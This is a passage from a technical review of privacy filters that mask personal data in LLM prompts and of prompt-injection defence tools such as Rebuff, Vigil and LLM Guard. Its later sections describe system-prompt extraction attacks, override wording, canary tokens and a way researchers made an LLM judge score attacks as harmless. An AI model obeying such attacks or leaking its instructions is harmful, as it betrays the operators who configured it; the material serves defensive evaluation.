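The 100% is also weak evidence, because the generator drew the references from a list of only five names and put them all in the same position on the page. NER's whole advantage in this test therefore comes from recognising five names in one layout. The applicants' names came from ten first names and ten last names. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus is short and uniform, and they expect all the designs to miss some data in real text.

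They also fitted the filter to the task by adding a stop-list, which discards any supposed name containing certain words, to keep spaCy from masking "pallet jack". If "jack" is on the list by itself, the filter would also fail to mask the name of a reference called Jack Fontaine. None of the five references seems to have had such a name, so the test couldn't reveal this error.

Results on more varied text can be far worse. Acharya and Shrestha (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, ran simple baselines on a public dataset with more than 200 labels for personal data and about 13 personal items per text. Regular expressions caught 12.6% of the items and a small spaCy model caught 6.0%. The regular expressions covered only a few of the labeled types, and spaCy's labels don't match the dataset's well, so a carefully configured filter would probably catch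 more.

### Accuracy by type of data

Two studies report Presidio's results separately for each type of personal data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, used it to clean medical and legal conversations before training models on them. They had inserted invented personal data, so they knew what Presidio should find. Jathanna ran it on 1,124 queries that the language model Claude Sonnet had written. The table uses Furukawa and Oprea's medical results, which are almost identical to the legal ones, and counts an item as caught even if Presidio gave it the wrong label.

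| Type of data | Furukawa and Oprea: precision | Furukawa and Oprea: recall | Jathanna: precision | Jathanna: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% | 80.5% | 61.4% |
| Person's name | 69% | 100% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Location | 56% | 62% | 89.2% | 99.7% |
| Date of birth | 13% | 100% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Payment card | – | – | 100% | 97.6% |
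| US driving licence | – | – | 35.0% | 87.5% |

Only email addresses score well in both columns. Presidio's date detector looks for dates in general, so it finds every birth date along with appointments and deadlines. In the medical conversations, it masked nearly seven other pieces of text for every real birth date. Some of these were medication quantities, which a model needs to answer a medical question safely.

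The results for locations differ partly because Furukawa and Oprea count street addresses as well as cities, while Jathanna counts cities, states and countries but not street addresses. If Presidio also has to give the right label, its precision and recall on Furukawa and Oprea's locations fall to 52% and 53%. Presidio left 38% of these locations unmasked. Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half remained unmasked, but that includes the 9% that Presidio masked under the wrong label.

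The gap for phone numbers is harder to explain. Furukawa and Oprea generated all their phone numbers in one US format, while Claude may have varied the format in Jathanna's queries. Jathanna also requires the detected text to match the true value exactly, so a number that Presidio found without its country code would count as a miss.

Jathanna's own filter did better than Presidio on nearly every type of personal data, with an overall F1 of 98.7% compared with 89.1%. But he chose its confidence thresholds on the same queries he used for testing, and acknowledges that this may inflate the result. He also reports that no query leaked any personal data, although the filter missed 4.4% of street addresses. He counts a leak only if the complete value remains in the text, so an address with just its house number removed doesn't count.

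### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In 2026, OpenAI released a specialised detector that companies can run on their own computers. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that uses 50 million of them for each token. The model looks for eight types of data, including passwords and other secrets, and labels each token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, as a whole item, or as ordinary text.

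The filter then checks that the labels are consistent with each other. Suppose the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.50 of being a complete name and 0.45 of beginning one, and gives "Morgan" 0.60 of ending a name and 0.30 of being a complete one. Choosing the most likely label for each word would produce a complete name followed by the end of a name that never began. The filter therefore compares only permitted sequences. A beginning followed by an end scores 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, and two complete names score 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the filter masks "Ben Morgan" as one name. Operators can adjust the scores for moving between labels, and making it easier to start an item raises recall but lowers precision.

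In its announcement, OpenAI claims state-of-the-art results on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark from AI4Privacy, after correcting errors in the benchmark's labels. The corrections raised the model's reported F1 only slightly, from 96% to 97.43%, according to a note on Hugging Face. They are reasonable in principle, since Acharya and Shrestha found 1,150 unmasked items in an earlier AI4Privacy collection.

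Other researchers have measured much lower accuracy. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) ran the filter on 100 synthetic forms, such as payslips and bank statements, from a test set that comes with the model. They report an F1 of 0.587, precision of 0.619 and recall of 0.627. That precision and recall would normally give an F1 of 0.623, so 0.587 may be an average over documents. Dates caused 44.5% of the false matches. After masking, 24.9% of the personal values were still readable in full, or about 1.6 of the 6.6 values in an average form.

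*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests OpenAI's filter on 32 datasets. The table compares its F1 scores on some of the English datasets with those of Presidio, GPT-4o, and GLiNER, an NER model that looks for whatever types of data the operator names.

| Test set | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
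| Financial documents | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| Medical questions | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beats Presidio on all five sets, but it does far better on AI4Privacy's data than on any other, so OpenAI's headline figure of 96% comes from unusually favourable data. Uppala's figure for AI4Privacy's data is much lower, at 0.855. OpenAI left out the types of data that its filter doesn't cover, which may explain some of the difference.

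Uppala's scoring also requires the start and end of each match to be exactly right. Sadani and Kumar noticed that the filter sometimes includes the space before a name. Unless the scoring removes that space, a correctly masked name counts as both a false match and a miss.

### Names and addresses outside English

A filter that misses unusual names exposes some customers more than others. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and may do worse on non-English text and non-Latin scripts. Non-English addresses were the largest source of misses in Sadani and Kumar's test, which included German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese forms.

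Uppala's results for European languages are more encouraging. On synthetic customer-support messages, the filter had an F1 of 0.596 in English, 0.620 in French, 0.601 in German, 0.645 in Spanish and 0.534 in Danish. Presidio's F1 fell from 0.430 in English to about 0.37 in German and Spanish, even with a spaCy model for each language.

Privacy Filter does much worse on people's names in MultiCoNER, a multilingual dataset for named-entity recognition. Its F1 was 0.397 in English, 0.252 in French, 0.268 in Hindi, 0.138 in Chinese, 0.038 in Persian and 0.027 in Ukrainian. The low scores may partly be by design, because OpenAI trained the filter to mask private individuals and leave public figures alone, and many people named in encyclopedic text are public figures. That wouldn't explain why the English score is about fifteen times the Ukrainian one. A company with Ukrainian or Persian customers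 should test the filter on their messages before using it.

Uppala concludes that names are the hardest type of personal data to find overall, with an average F1 of 0.40, followed by addresses at 0.49. But in the five English datasets with published figures, names average 0.57 and addresses 0.52. The overall averages may include datasets in other languages, which could explain much of the difficulty with names.

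Training on local examples seems to help. After fine-tuning on only 100 labelled messages in each language, the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.756 in French, 0.828 in German and 0.760 in Spanish, all well above Privacy Filter's scores. But the comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted any overlap with the true item as a match for that model but required exact boundaries for Privacy Filter.

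### What a miss and a false match cost

When a filter misses an item, personal data goes to the model's provider and often into logs. The company can't take it back. The chance of missing at least one item grows with the number of items in a document. If a filter catches 95% of items independently, it catches all nine in one of the resumes only 63% of the time. At 99%, it still misses something in about one such resume in twelve.

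Details that look harmless separately can also identify a person when combined. According to research by Latanya Sweeney that Jathanna cites, ZIP code, date of birth and gender together identify 87% of the US population. Jathanna's filter warns the user about ten such combinations. The resume filters keep the applicant's city and employer because the model needs them, so someone might still be able to identify the applicant even when recall is 100%.

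A false match removes something the model may need. If the bank's customer asks why her transfer on 3 March failed and the filter masks the date, the assistant may look at the wrong transfer. The loss is often trivial because the masked date or place doesn't affect the answer. But it can be serious in medical or legal questions, and the user may never learn that the model answered a different question.

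F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which rarely reflects these costs. De Bourcy and colleagues also used F2, which gives recall more weight, when they chose settings for their filter:

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.324 and a recall of 0.818 on medical questions, and 0.638 and 0.490 on financial documents. By F1, it did better on the financial documents, at 0.554 compared with 0.464. By F2, it did better on the medical questions, at 0.627 compared with 0.514. A company worried mainly about disclosure should prefer the second ranking, although about two thirds of what the filter marked in the medical questions didn't count as correct.

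The same reasoning gives a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of text is personal data, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false match. Masking is the cheaper choice on average when *p*M is greater than (1 − *p*)F, which means

*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false match, the filter should mask anything with at least a 10% chance of being personal data. A jailbreak filter that blocks prompts usually needs a higher threshold. A false alarm blocks the user's whole request instead of masking a few words, and a miss often does no harm because the model refuses the prompt anyway.

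Personal data is also much more common than attacks. If one candidate piece of text in 20 is personal data, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 83%, compared with 8% in the earlier example of rare attacks. The operator can therefore use a looser setting that flags more text.

Presidio's scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the formula. An operator has to label a sample of real prompts and measure what each threshold misses and what it wrongly removes, preferably separately for each type of data. A bank might mask everything that looks like a card number but mask dates only when they follow a word such as "born". Yashwant and colleagues recommend repeating both measurements before every change to the patterns or the model.

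## Replacing personal data and what it costs the answer

After finding personal data, a filter can delete it or put something else in its place. Suppose a user asks an assistant this question:

"Ruth Adler, a radiologist at Ashby Hospital, lent Tom Hale £900 for 30 days on 3 March. Tom says he repaid Ruth on 9 April. How late was he?"

The loan was due on 2 April, so the answer is seven days. The table shows the first two sentences after five kinds of replacement. Generalisation also makes the job and employer vaguer, while the other methods change only names and dates.

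| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | , a radiologist at Ashby Hospital, lent £900 for 30 days on. says he repaid on. |
| Uniform mask | [REDACTED], a radiologist at Ashby Hospital, lent [REDACTED] £900 for 30 days on [REDACTED]. [REDACTED] says he repaid [REDACTED] on [REDACTED]. |
| Numbered placeholders | [PERSON_1], a radiologist at Ashby Hospital, lent [PERSON_2] £900 for 30 days on [DATE_1]. [PERSON_2] says he repaid [PERSON_1] on [DATE_2]. |
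| Surrogates | Claire Moss, a radiologist at Ashby Hospital, lent Paul West £900 for 30 days on 12 June. Paul says he repaid Claire on 5 July. |
| Generalisation | A woman who works in health care lent a man £900 for 30 days in March. The man says he repaid the woman in April. |

Deleting personal data leaves broken sentences. A uniform mask shows where the gaps are, but the model has to infer that the man who repaid the money is the one who borrowed it, which is easy here but much harder in a dispute among five people. Numbered placeholders preserve who did what, as long as the filter gives "Tom" and "Tom Hale" the same number. With any of these methods, the model can't count the days, but it can report that the dates are missing.

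Surrogates read naturally, which can make them more dangerous. The invented dates are 23 days apart, so the model would answer that the borrower repaid a week early. The filter would then put Tom's real name into the wrong answer. Moving every date by the same number of days avoids this error. For example, 14 May and 20 June are still 37 days apart. The model could still answer a question about weekends or tax years incorrectly.

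Generalisation says nothing false, but from "March" and "April" the model can work out only that Tom was at most 30 days late.

### Putting the real values back

The filter keeps a table that links each replacement to its original, such as [PERSON_1] to Ruth Adler. When the answer arrives, the filter searches it for each replacement and puts the original back. This is simple with placeholders, because a string like [PERSON_1] almost never occurs by chance.

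Surrogates are harder to restore because the model may shorten or inflect them. Jathanna's filter, SurrogateShield, first looks for complete surrogates, then for single words from those it didn't find, and finally for approximate matches. It doesn't look for single words from a name it has already restored. Otherwise, after restoring "Ashley Wise", it could also replace the "Ashley" in "Ashley County" and name a different county. If an answer uses the full name once and then just "Ashley", the filter would therefore probably leave the invented first name in place.

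The application has to keep two histories of a conversation, one with the real values for the user and one with replacements for the model. If it sent the restored answers back to the model with the next question, it would disclose the real values they contain.

Anyone who has both the table and the masked prompts can undo the masking, so the table needs as much protection as the original data. Jathanna encrypts a separate table for each conversation and never sends it to the model's provider. He says this protects against a lost device, but the secret used to derive the keys is a file on the same device. A thief who could read the whole disk could decrypt the tables, unless the disk was also encrypted. Keeping the table only in memory and discarding it after the conversation is safer, but then nobody can restore the personal data in old answers.

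The filter also needs a source of surrogates. Sadani and Kumar compared random values from Faker, a library that generates fake data, with names, addresses and dates proposed by a small language model. In an early version, the model replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with the same "Alice Johnson", which it had copied from an example in its instructions. Giving the model examples in the matching language largely fixed this. The model's surrogates made the text more natural, but each document took 41 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.6 seconds for Faker.

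Real values remained readable equally often with placeholders and both kinds of surrogate, because the same detector had missed them in all three cases. The missed values may be harder to notice among surrogates, since a real name stands out among placeholders but is hard to tell from invented names.

### SurrogateShield's utility and leak claims

Jathanna tested whether surrogates preserve more of a query's meaning than placeholders. He used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings and gives identical texts a score of 1. On 1,123 of his 1,124 queries, SurrogateShield's altered versions averaged 0.949 and Presidio's placeholder versions averaged 0.816.

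Jathanna acknowledges that this measures the similarity of the questions and not the quality of the answers, but he still calls it a lower bound on actual utility. It isn't one, because changing the dates in the loan question barely alters the wording but makes the answer wrong. The test also compares different detectors along with different kinds of replacement, and Presidio masks many dates that SurrogateShield leaves alone. Running SurrogateShield's detector with placeholders would have isolated the benefit of surrogates.

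His claim that no real personal data left the device is also weaker than it sounds. In the 1,060 queries with complete records, the detectors missed 77 of 2,282 values. Only values left whole count as leaks, so the claim can hold only if the filter altered some part of each of the 77. A partial change may not hide much. When a user asks for pharmacies near an address, the filter is designed to change only the house number, by 2 to 8. The provider still receives the street and town, and someone who knows the rule has only 14 house numbers to consider.

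He also asked the model Claude Haiku to recover 196 hidden values. It recovered three from the placeholder versions and none from the surrogate versions. If both methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the placeholder versions about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that surrogates are safer.

### Masking only what the question doesn't need

In *PII-Bench*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how masking affects answers. Their benchmark has 2,842 synthetic examples, each with a description of one or more people, a question, and labels showing which personal details are needed to answer it. For instance, judging whether someone suits a senior research job requires her education and work history but not her phone number.

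The masking test used 200 descriptions. GPT-4o answered each with nothing masked, with all personal data masked, and with only the unneeded personal data masked. The privacy score is the share of personal data removed. The utility score combines the embedding similarity between the answers given with and without masking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rating of how well the answer given with masking answers the question.

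| Masking | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All personal data | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Only what the question doesn't need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Utility measures how close an answer is to the unmasked answer, which may itself be wrong, so a score of 0.52 doesn't mean that 52% of the answers were correct. Shen and colleagues prefer selective masking because it has the highest average of privacy and utility, 0.86, when the two are weighted equally. Masking everything would score highest if privacy had more than about 69% of the weight, which a hospital might consider reasonable.

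The selective result probably also assumes perfect decisions about what to mask. The average benchmark question needs 2.28 of 13.3 personal details, or 17%, and masking exactly the other 83% would give the reported privacy score. A filter in actual use would have to decide what to mask without labels showing which details each question needs.

Shen and colleagues tested that decision separately. On descriptions of one person, GPT-4o identified the needed details with an F1 of 0.63, or 0.72 when it combined several attempts. People scored 0.95. Small models that a company might run on its own computers scored 0.33 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.41 (Qwen2.5 7B). Their poor performance is a serious problem because asking a large remote model what to hide discloses the data to it.

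Giving the models a list of the personal details in the text to choose from raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.84 and Qwen's to 0.77. Shen and colleagues consider this impractical because such lists are rarely available. But a detector produces an imperfect list, so a filter could run the detector first and use a local model only to choose which items to keep.

### How much a prompt can lose

Questions in PII-Bench are written to depend on particular personal details, so masking everything was bound to make the answers worse. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the most personal information that could be taken out of real prompts without making the answer worse. They could replace each personal detail with a placeholder, generalise it or keep it. A prompt with ten details has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions, so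 they searched from the most private version towards the least private and stopped at the first acceptable answer. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o judged the answers after the real values had been restored.

| Model answering | Placeholder | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion parameters | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Exaone Deep, 32 billion | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
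| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 needed few of the real values, while the smallest model needed most of them. Size wasn't the only factor, since Exaone did worse than the much smaller Qwen 7B. On multiple-choice medical and legal questions, GPT-4.1 didn't need 98% of the details, but all nine models had already answered those questions correctly five times. The models may have seen some of the questions in training.

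The search shows what is possible, but a filter can't use it. The search decides whether a masked prompt gives a good enough answer by comparing that answer with the one for the original prompt, so the model has to receive the unmasked prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to predict directly which details to hide. Most predictions revealed more than GPT-5 needed, often because the models generalised a detail where a placeholder would have worked. This weakens privacy, because two other language models recovered 6% to 15% of the generalised values, depending on the dataset, compared with 3% to 8% of those behind placeholders.

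### A local model that rewrites the prompt

Instead of replacing private details one by one, a model on the user's side can write a new prompt that omits them. In Li, Raghuram and colleagues' *PAPILLON* (2024), this local model sends the new prompt to a stronger remote model, then combines the reply with the original question to produce the final answer. For example, a request to polish a message about a named customer's clothes might become a general request for a polite message about an order.

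Li and colleagues tested this on 237 real user prompts containing personal data, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. The quality column gives the share of answers that a language-model judge rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer.

| System | Quality | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, masked prompt | 77.2% | 0% |
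| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | None |

Masking lowered quality by 11 percentage points, and PAPILLON recovered most of that. But the local model alone disclosed nothing and still did better than GPT-4o-mini with masked prompts. PAPILLON beat the local model by 4 points, or nine or ten prompts, which could easily be due to chance or to the judge. People agreed with the judge only 65% to 71% of the time. Delegating to a remote model makes more sense when it is much stronger than the local one.

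Masked prompts score zero by definition, because Li and colleagues identified the private details by having a language model mask them, then used the same masked text for this test. If the model overlooked a detail, the test does not count it as a leak for any system.

Rewriting a prompt can also change the task. PAPILLON once turned a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport. Placeholders may remove facts the model needs, but they don't change the task.

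### Identifying someone without a name

Four of the five versions of the loan question still contain "a radiologist at Ashby Hospital". If the hospital has only one, anyone can find her name on its website. Jathanna gives a similar example, in which a user says she is the only radiologist at a named hospital. He acknowledges that his filter can't detect the risk in general.

Each added detail reduces the number of people who match a description. In a country with 50 million adults, suppose one in 5,000 is a radiologist and one in 2,500 lives in Ashby. If jobs are spread evenly, four people are radiologists in Ashby. Adding the person's employer, sex or approximate age may reduce that to one. The risk depends on how rare the combination of details is, so "a teacher in London" may need no masking while "a radiologist in Ashby" does. A detector that only recognises types of data cannot distinguish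 these cases.

Details can also accumulate over a conversation, because applications usually send the earlier messages again with each new one. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a filter that keeps a running score. Each type of personal data has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a location and 0.3 for an organisation. The weight increases by 30% for every other type already mentioned. If a user gives her name, employer and town in separate messages, the score rises from 0.60 to 1.17 and then to

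(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5) × 1.6 = 2.24

At 2.0, the filter replaces the personal data in the whole conversation with surrogates. It blocks payment card numbers and similar identifiers from the first message.

The score depends only on which types of personal data have appeared in the conversation, because what Panjwani describes as a graph of risky combinations links every type that has appeared to every other. The rarity of a value doesn't affect the score, and job titles aren't among the types.

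In four synthetic conversations of 7 to 10 messages, CAMP reportedly exposed no types of personal data to the model, while Presidio, checking one message at a time, exposed three to six. CAMP's zero can't apply to the whole conversation, because CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which happened between turns 2 and 5. By then the provider may already have real names. Someone with the provider's logs could also compare the original history with the rewritten one and see which surrogate replaced which name. Only details that first appear at or after the threshold are really protected.

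Masking everything from the first message, with one table for the whole conversation, would avoid that gap. It might make more answers worse, but Panjwani doesn't measure this. He reports that CAMP's answers remained coherent but doesn't score whether they were correct. CAMP replaces salaries with random realistic ones, so a user asking what mortgage she can afford could get a coherent answer based on the wrong income.

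### Whether masked text is still personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information. The organisation must keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures. A table linking [PERSON_1] to Ruth Adler is such information, so the masked prompt is still personal data for the company that holds the table.

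The model's provider doesn't have the table. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with random codes and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the Board could link the codes to names, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor decided that the Board had failed in its duty to inform these people.

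In the official notice, EUR-Lex's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the dispute falls under Regulation 2018/1725, which covers EU institutions. The ruling also matters for companies because that regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for the recipient. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* notes that this depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the Court also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them and that the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects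 the data.

This suggests that a bank that masks its customers' messages should name the provider, or the kind of provider, when it collects their data, even if the provider could never identify them. Whether the provider holds personal data depends on what the masking leaves in the message. A question about a failed transfer may identify nobody once the name and account number are replaced, but the loan question with numbered placeholders still points to a radiologist at Ashby Hospital. If Ruth asks it from her own account with the provider, the provider may know who she is without reading the prompt.

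## How the checks are combined in working tools

Most tools run several checks on each prompt and use a rule to combine the results into one decision. The rule can matter as much as the checks. A tool that blocks a prompt when any single check flags it catches more attacks than one that requires two checks to agree, but it also blocks more harmless prompts.

### Rebuff, Vigil and LLM Guard

*Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) is an open-source tool with four layers. The first scores how closely a prompt matches known attack phrases. The second asks a general language model to rate the prompt between 0 and 1, and the third finds the most similar entries in a store of attack embeddings. The fourth adds a canary token, described below, and checks the model's answer. For a short override request aimed at a database, Rebuff returned 0.75 from the phrase match, 1.0 from the language model and 0.81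 from the embedding store.

Vigil, written by Adam Swanda, combines YARA rules, a fine-tuned classifier, canary tokens and a store of known attacks. It can also compare the prompt with the answer, on the theory that an attack and its answer differ in meaning more than an ordinary question and its answer do. The tool's documentation, *Vigil*, gives the results for a three-word override phrase. A YARA rule matched, the classifier scored the phrase 0.993, above its threshold of 0.98, and the store held the same phrase at a cosine distance of almost zero. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a low number means a close match. Variants with one or two words changed were at distances of 0.03 to 0.07.

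Protect AI's *LLM Guard* provides separate scanners for secrets, invisible text, banned phrases, toxicity and much else, and developers turn on the ones their application needs. One scanner masks personal data in the prompt and another restores it in the answer.

Rebuff, LLM Guard and Vigil do not seem to be under active development. Two reviews by Suphi Cankurt, *Rebuff* and *LLM Guard*, report that Protect AI has archived both projects, which makes their code read-only. In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post from the competing vendor Grepture, Ben gives 9 July 2026 as the date LLM Guard was archived. Vigil's latest release is from 2023, according to RepositoryStats, and SourcePulse's *vigil-llm by deadbits* lists the last change to Vigil's code as a year old.

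| Tool | Checks on the prompt | Checks on the answer | Last release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | Phrase matching, language-model judge, attack store | Canary token | January 2024 | Archived May 2025 |
| Vigil | YARA rules, classifier, attack store | Canary token, comparison with the prompt | December 2023 | Inactive |
| LLM Guard | 15 optional scanners, including masking and an injection classifier | 20 optional scanners | May 2025 | Archived July 2026 |

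Archived code still runs, and an operator can add entries to an attack store or write new YARA rules, but Protect AI won't retrain the classifier or fix security holes. A third-party project, *llm guardrails maintained*, has forked LLM Guard and promises security updates.

Rebuff and Vigil were never finished products. Rebuff's documentation calls it a prototype, and Swanda told Help Net Security that he didn't expect people to use Vigil directly in production. Their designs are still worth studying because many other open-source tools use the same techniques and researchers have measured how well each part works.

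### Canary tokens

A canary token is a random string that the filter adds to the system prompt solely to detect leaks. If the string appears in an answer, the model has probably revealed its instructions. Vigil's default token has 16 hexadecimal characters, which allows about 18 billion billion values, so it won't turn up by accident.

Vigil also has a second mode, in which the prompt includes an instruction to put the token in every answer. A missing token suggests that an injection has overridden the original instructions.

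In both modes the check needs the model's answer, so it isn't an input filter by itself. When a prompt leaks a token, Rebuff adds the prompt's embedding to its attack store. Its input filter can then match later prompts with similar wording to the stored attack and block them before the model sees them. Vigil can also add a prompt to its store when enough of its scanners flag it.

### When the store learns the wrong thing

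An automatic update can also add a harmless prompt to the stored attacks. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to repeat the instructions above about overseas transfers, meaning the ones in its last answer. If the model prints its system prompt instead, including the token, the filter stores the request as an attack and may then block other customers who ask for instructions on overseas transfers.

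Mistakes like this don't correct themselves, because a blocked question never reaches the model and so there is no evidence that it was harmless. If a match with the store also counts towards adding new entries, the mistake can spread, because wrongly blocked questions are added to the store and similar questions can then be blocked too. Vigil requires several scanners to agree, which makes this less likely, though a question about system instructions could easily trigger more than one of them.

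An attacker could exploit automatic updates by attaching an obvious attack to ordinary customer wording, so that the filter starts blocking customers' messages. An operator might therefore put new entries on a trial list first, which records matches without blocking anything, so that someone can read a week of matches before the entries take effect. This gives up some of the speed of automatic updates, but the delay does little harm if attacks are rare.

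### Requiring one check or several to agree

The effect of the decision rule is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a tool has three checks, each of which catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent. If any one check may block, a harmless prompt has to pass all three, so the share flagged is

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

| Checks that must flag the prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
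|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.97% | 99.2% |
| At least two | 0.03% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 51.2% |

Requiring two of the three checks to agree beats any single check on both measures, but this result depends on their errors being independent. Checks that react to the same words tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a security trainer who quotes an attack could well trigger a phrase match, an attack store and a classifier at once. If all three checks flagged exactly the same 1% of harmless prompts, every rule in the table would give a false positive rate of 1%.

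A second check improves recall only if it catches attacks that the first one misses, so a weak check that works differently may help more than a strong one that works the same way.

### 11,000 attempts to extract a system prompt

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the parts of all three tools on the same prompts. They built an assistant on GPT-3.5-turbo that answers questions about documents, then wrote 1,000 prompts for each of 11 classes of attack meant to make it reveal its system prompt. The classes covered plain requests, override wording, padding, instructions about how the answer should begin, altered spelling, and combinations of these. They also used 1,000 ordinary requests to the same assistant as the harmless set.

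The recall figures cover only attacks that worked on the assistant, so they don't count blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. Most of the attacks are outdated, though. About 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The table gives results for the individual scanners. Gakh and Bahsi chose several of the thresholds using the same prompts they tested on, which makes those results look better than they would on new prompts.

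| Scanner | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YARA rules (Vigil) | 24.8% | None |
| Phrase matching (Rebuff) | 33% | None |
| Attack store (Vigil) | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Attack store (Rebuff) | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Attack store with added examples (Rebuff) | 93.0% | 0.6% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.92 (LLM Guard) | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.98 (Vigil) | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.999 (Vigil) | 96.8% | 1.4% |
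| GPT-3.5-turbo as judge (Rebuff) | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge (Rebuff) | 86.8% | 2.1% |

In the combined test, Vigil flagged every prompt that matched a YARA rule and flagged no harmless prompts. The YARA rules' false positive rate must therefore have been zero, though the paper doesn't report it separately.

Gakh and Bahsi expected the YARA rules to catch 27.3% of attacks, because only three of the 11 classes contain override wording in normal spelling. The rules caught slightly fewer because some prompts used a verb that the rules didn't include. Rebuff's phrase matching also caught override wording with altered spelling, but it was much slower than YARA, and Gakh and Bahsi thought its recall was too low to justify the extra time.

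How well the attack stores worked depended on which prompts they contained. Both tools used the same two public collections, which consist mainly of override and role-play attacks. Vigil's store caught every prompt in two of the classes with override wording but only 55.9% of plain requests with altered spelling. When the researchers added prompts with altered spelling to Rebuff's store, its recall on that class rose from 71.8% to 99.7%. A gain this large is unsurprising if the added prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts.

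LLM Guard and Vigil used the same classifier, so the large difference in false positives comes mostly from the threshold. LLM Guard fixed it at 0.92 and returned only 0 or 1, according to Gakh and Bahsi, while Vigil returned the classifier's score. Raising the threshold from 0.92 to 0.999 cut false positives from 12.7% to 1.4% and reduced recall by only 3 points. LLM Guard can also score a prompt sentence by sentence, which caught every attack but raised false positives to 15.7%.

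The choice of judge mattered even more. GPT-3.5-turbo, Rebuff's default judge, flagged half of the harmless prompts, and it still flagged 48.8% at Rebuff's own threshold of 0.9. Because any one layer can flag a prompt, Rebuff with its default settings would have stopped about half of the harmless requests in this test, however good its other layers were.

Some attacks also took control of the judge, as Corll warned they could, and made GPT-3.5-turbo answer the attacker instead of returning a score. Gakh and Bahsi then found a way to make the judge score an attack as harmless, which also worked on GPT-4o. They attribute the weakness to the way Rebuff inserts the user's text into the judge's instructions, not to the quality of the model, and they reported it to the developers. The recall figures in the table don't cover attacks of this kind.

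### Why the canary tokens failed

Vigil's canary check caught none of the attacks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of the attacks in any class. The model revealed its instructions but left out the canary token. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the token as part of the instructions, perhaps because the symbols around it look like code comment markers. Moving the token to the middle of the system prompt didn't improve Vigil's detection rate.

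Detection improved when the researchers added a line to Rebuff's system prompt describing the canary token as a secret that the model should include only when someone asked for its instructions. The check then caught 72% of attacks on average, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the class of attack. Even so, the absence of the token doesn't show that nothing leaked, because the check needs the token to appear in recognisable form, and a model can reveal its instructions in a paraphrase or another encoding.

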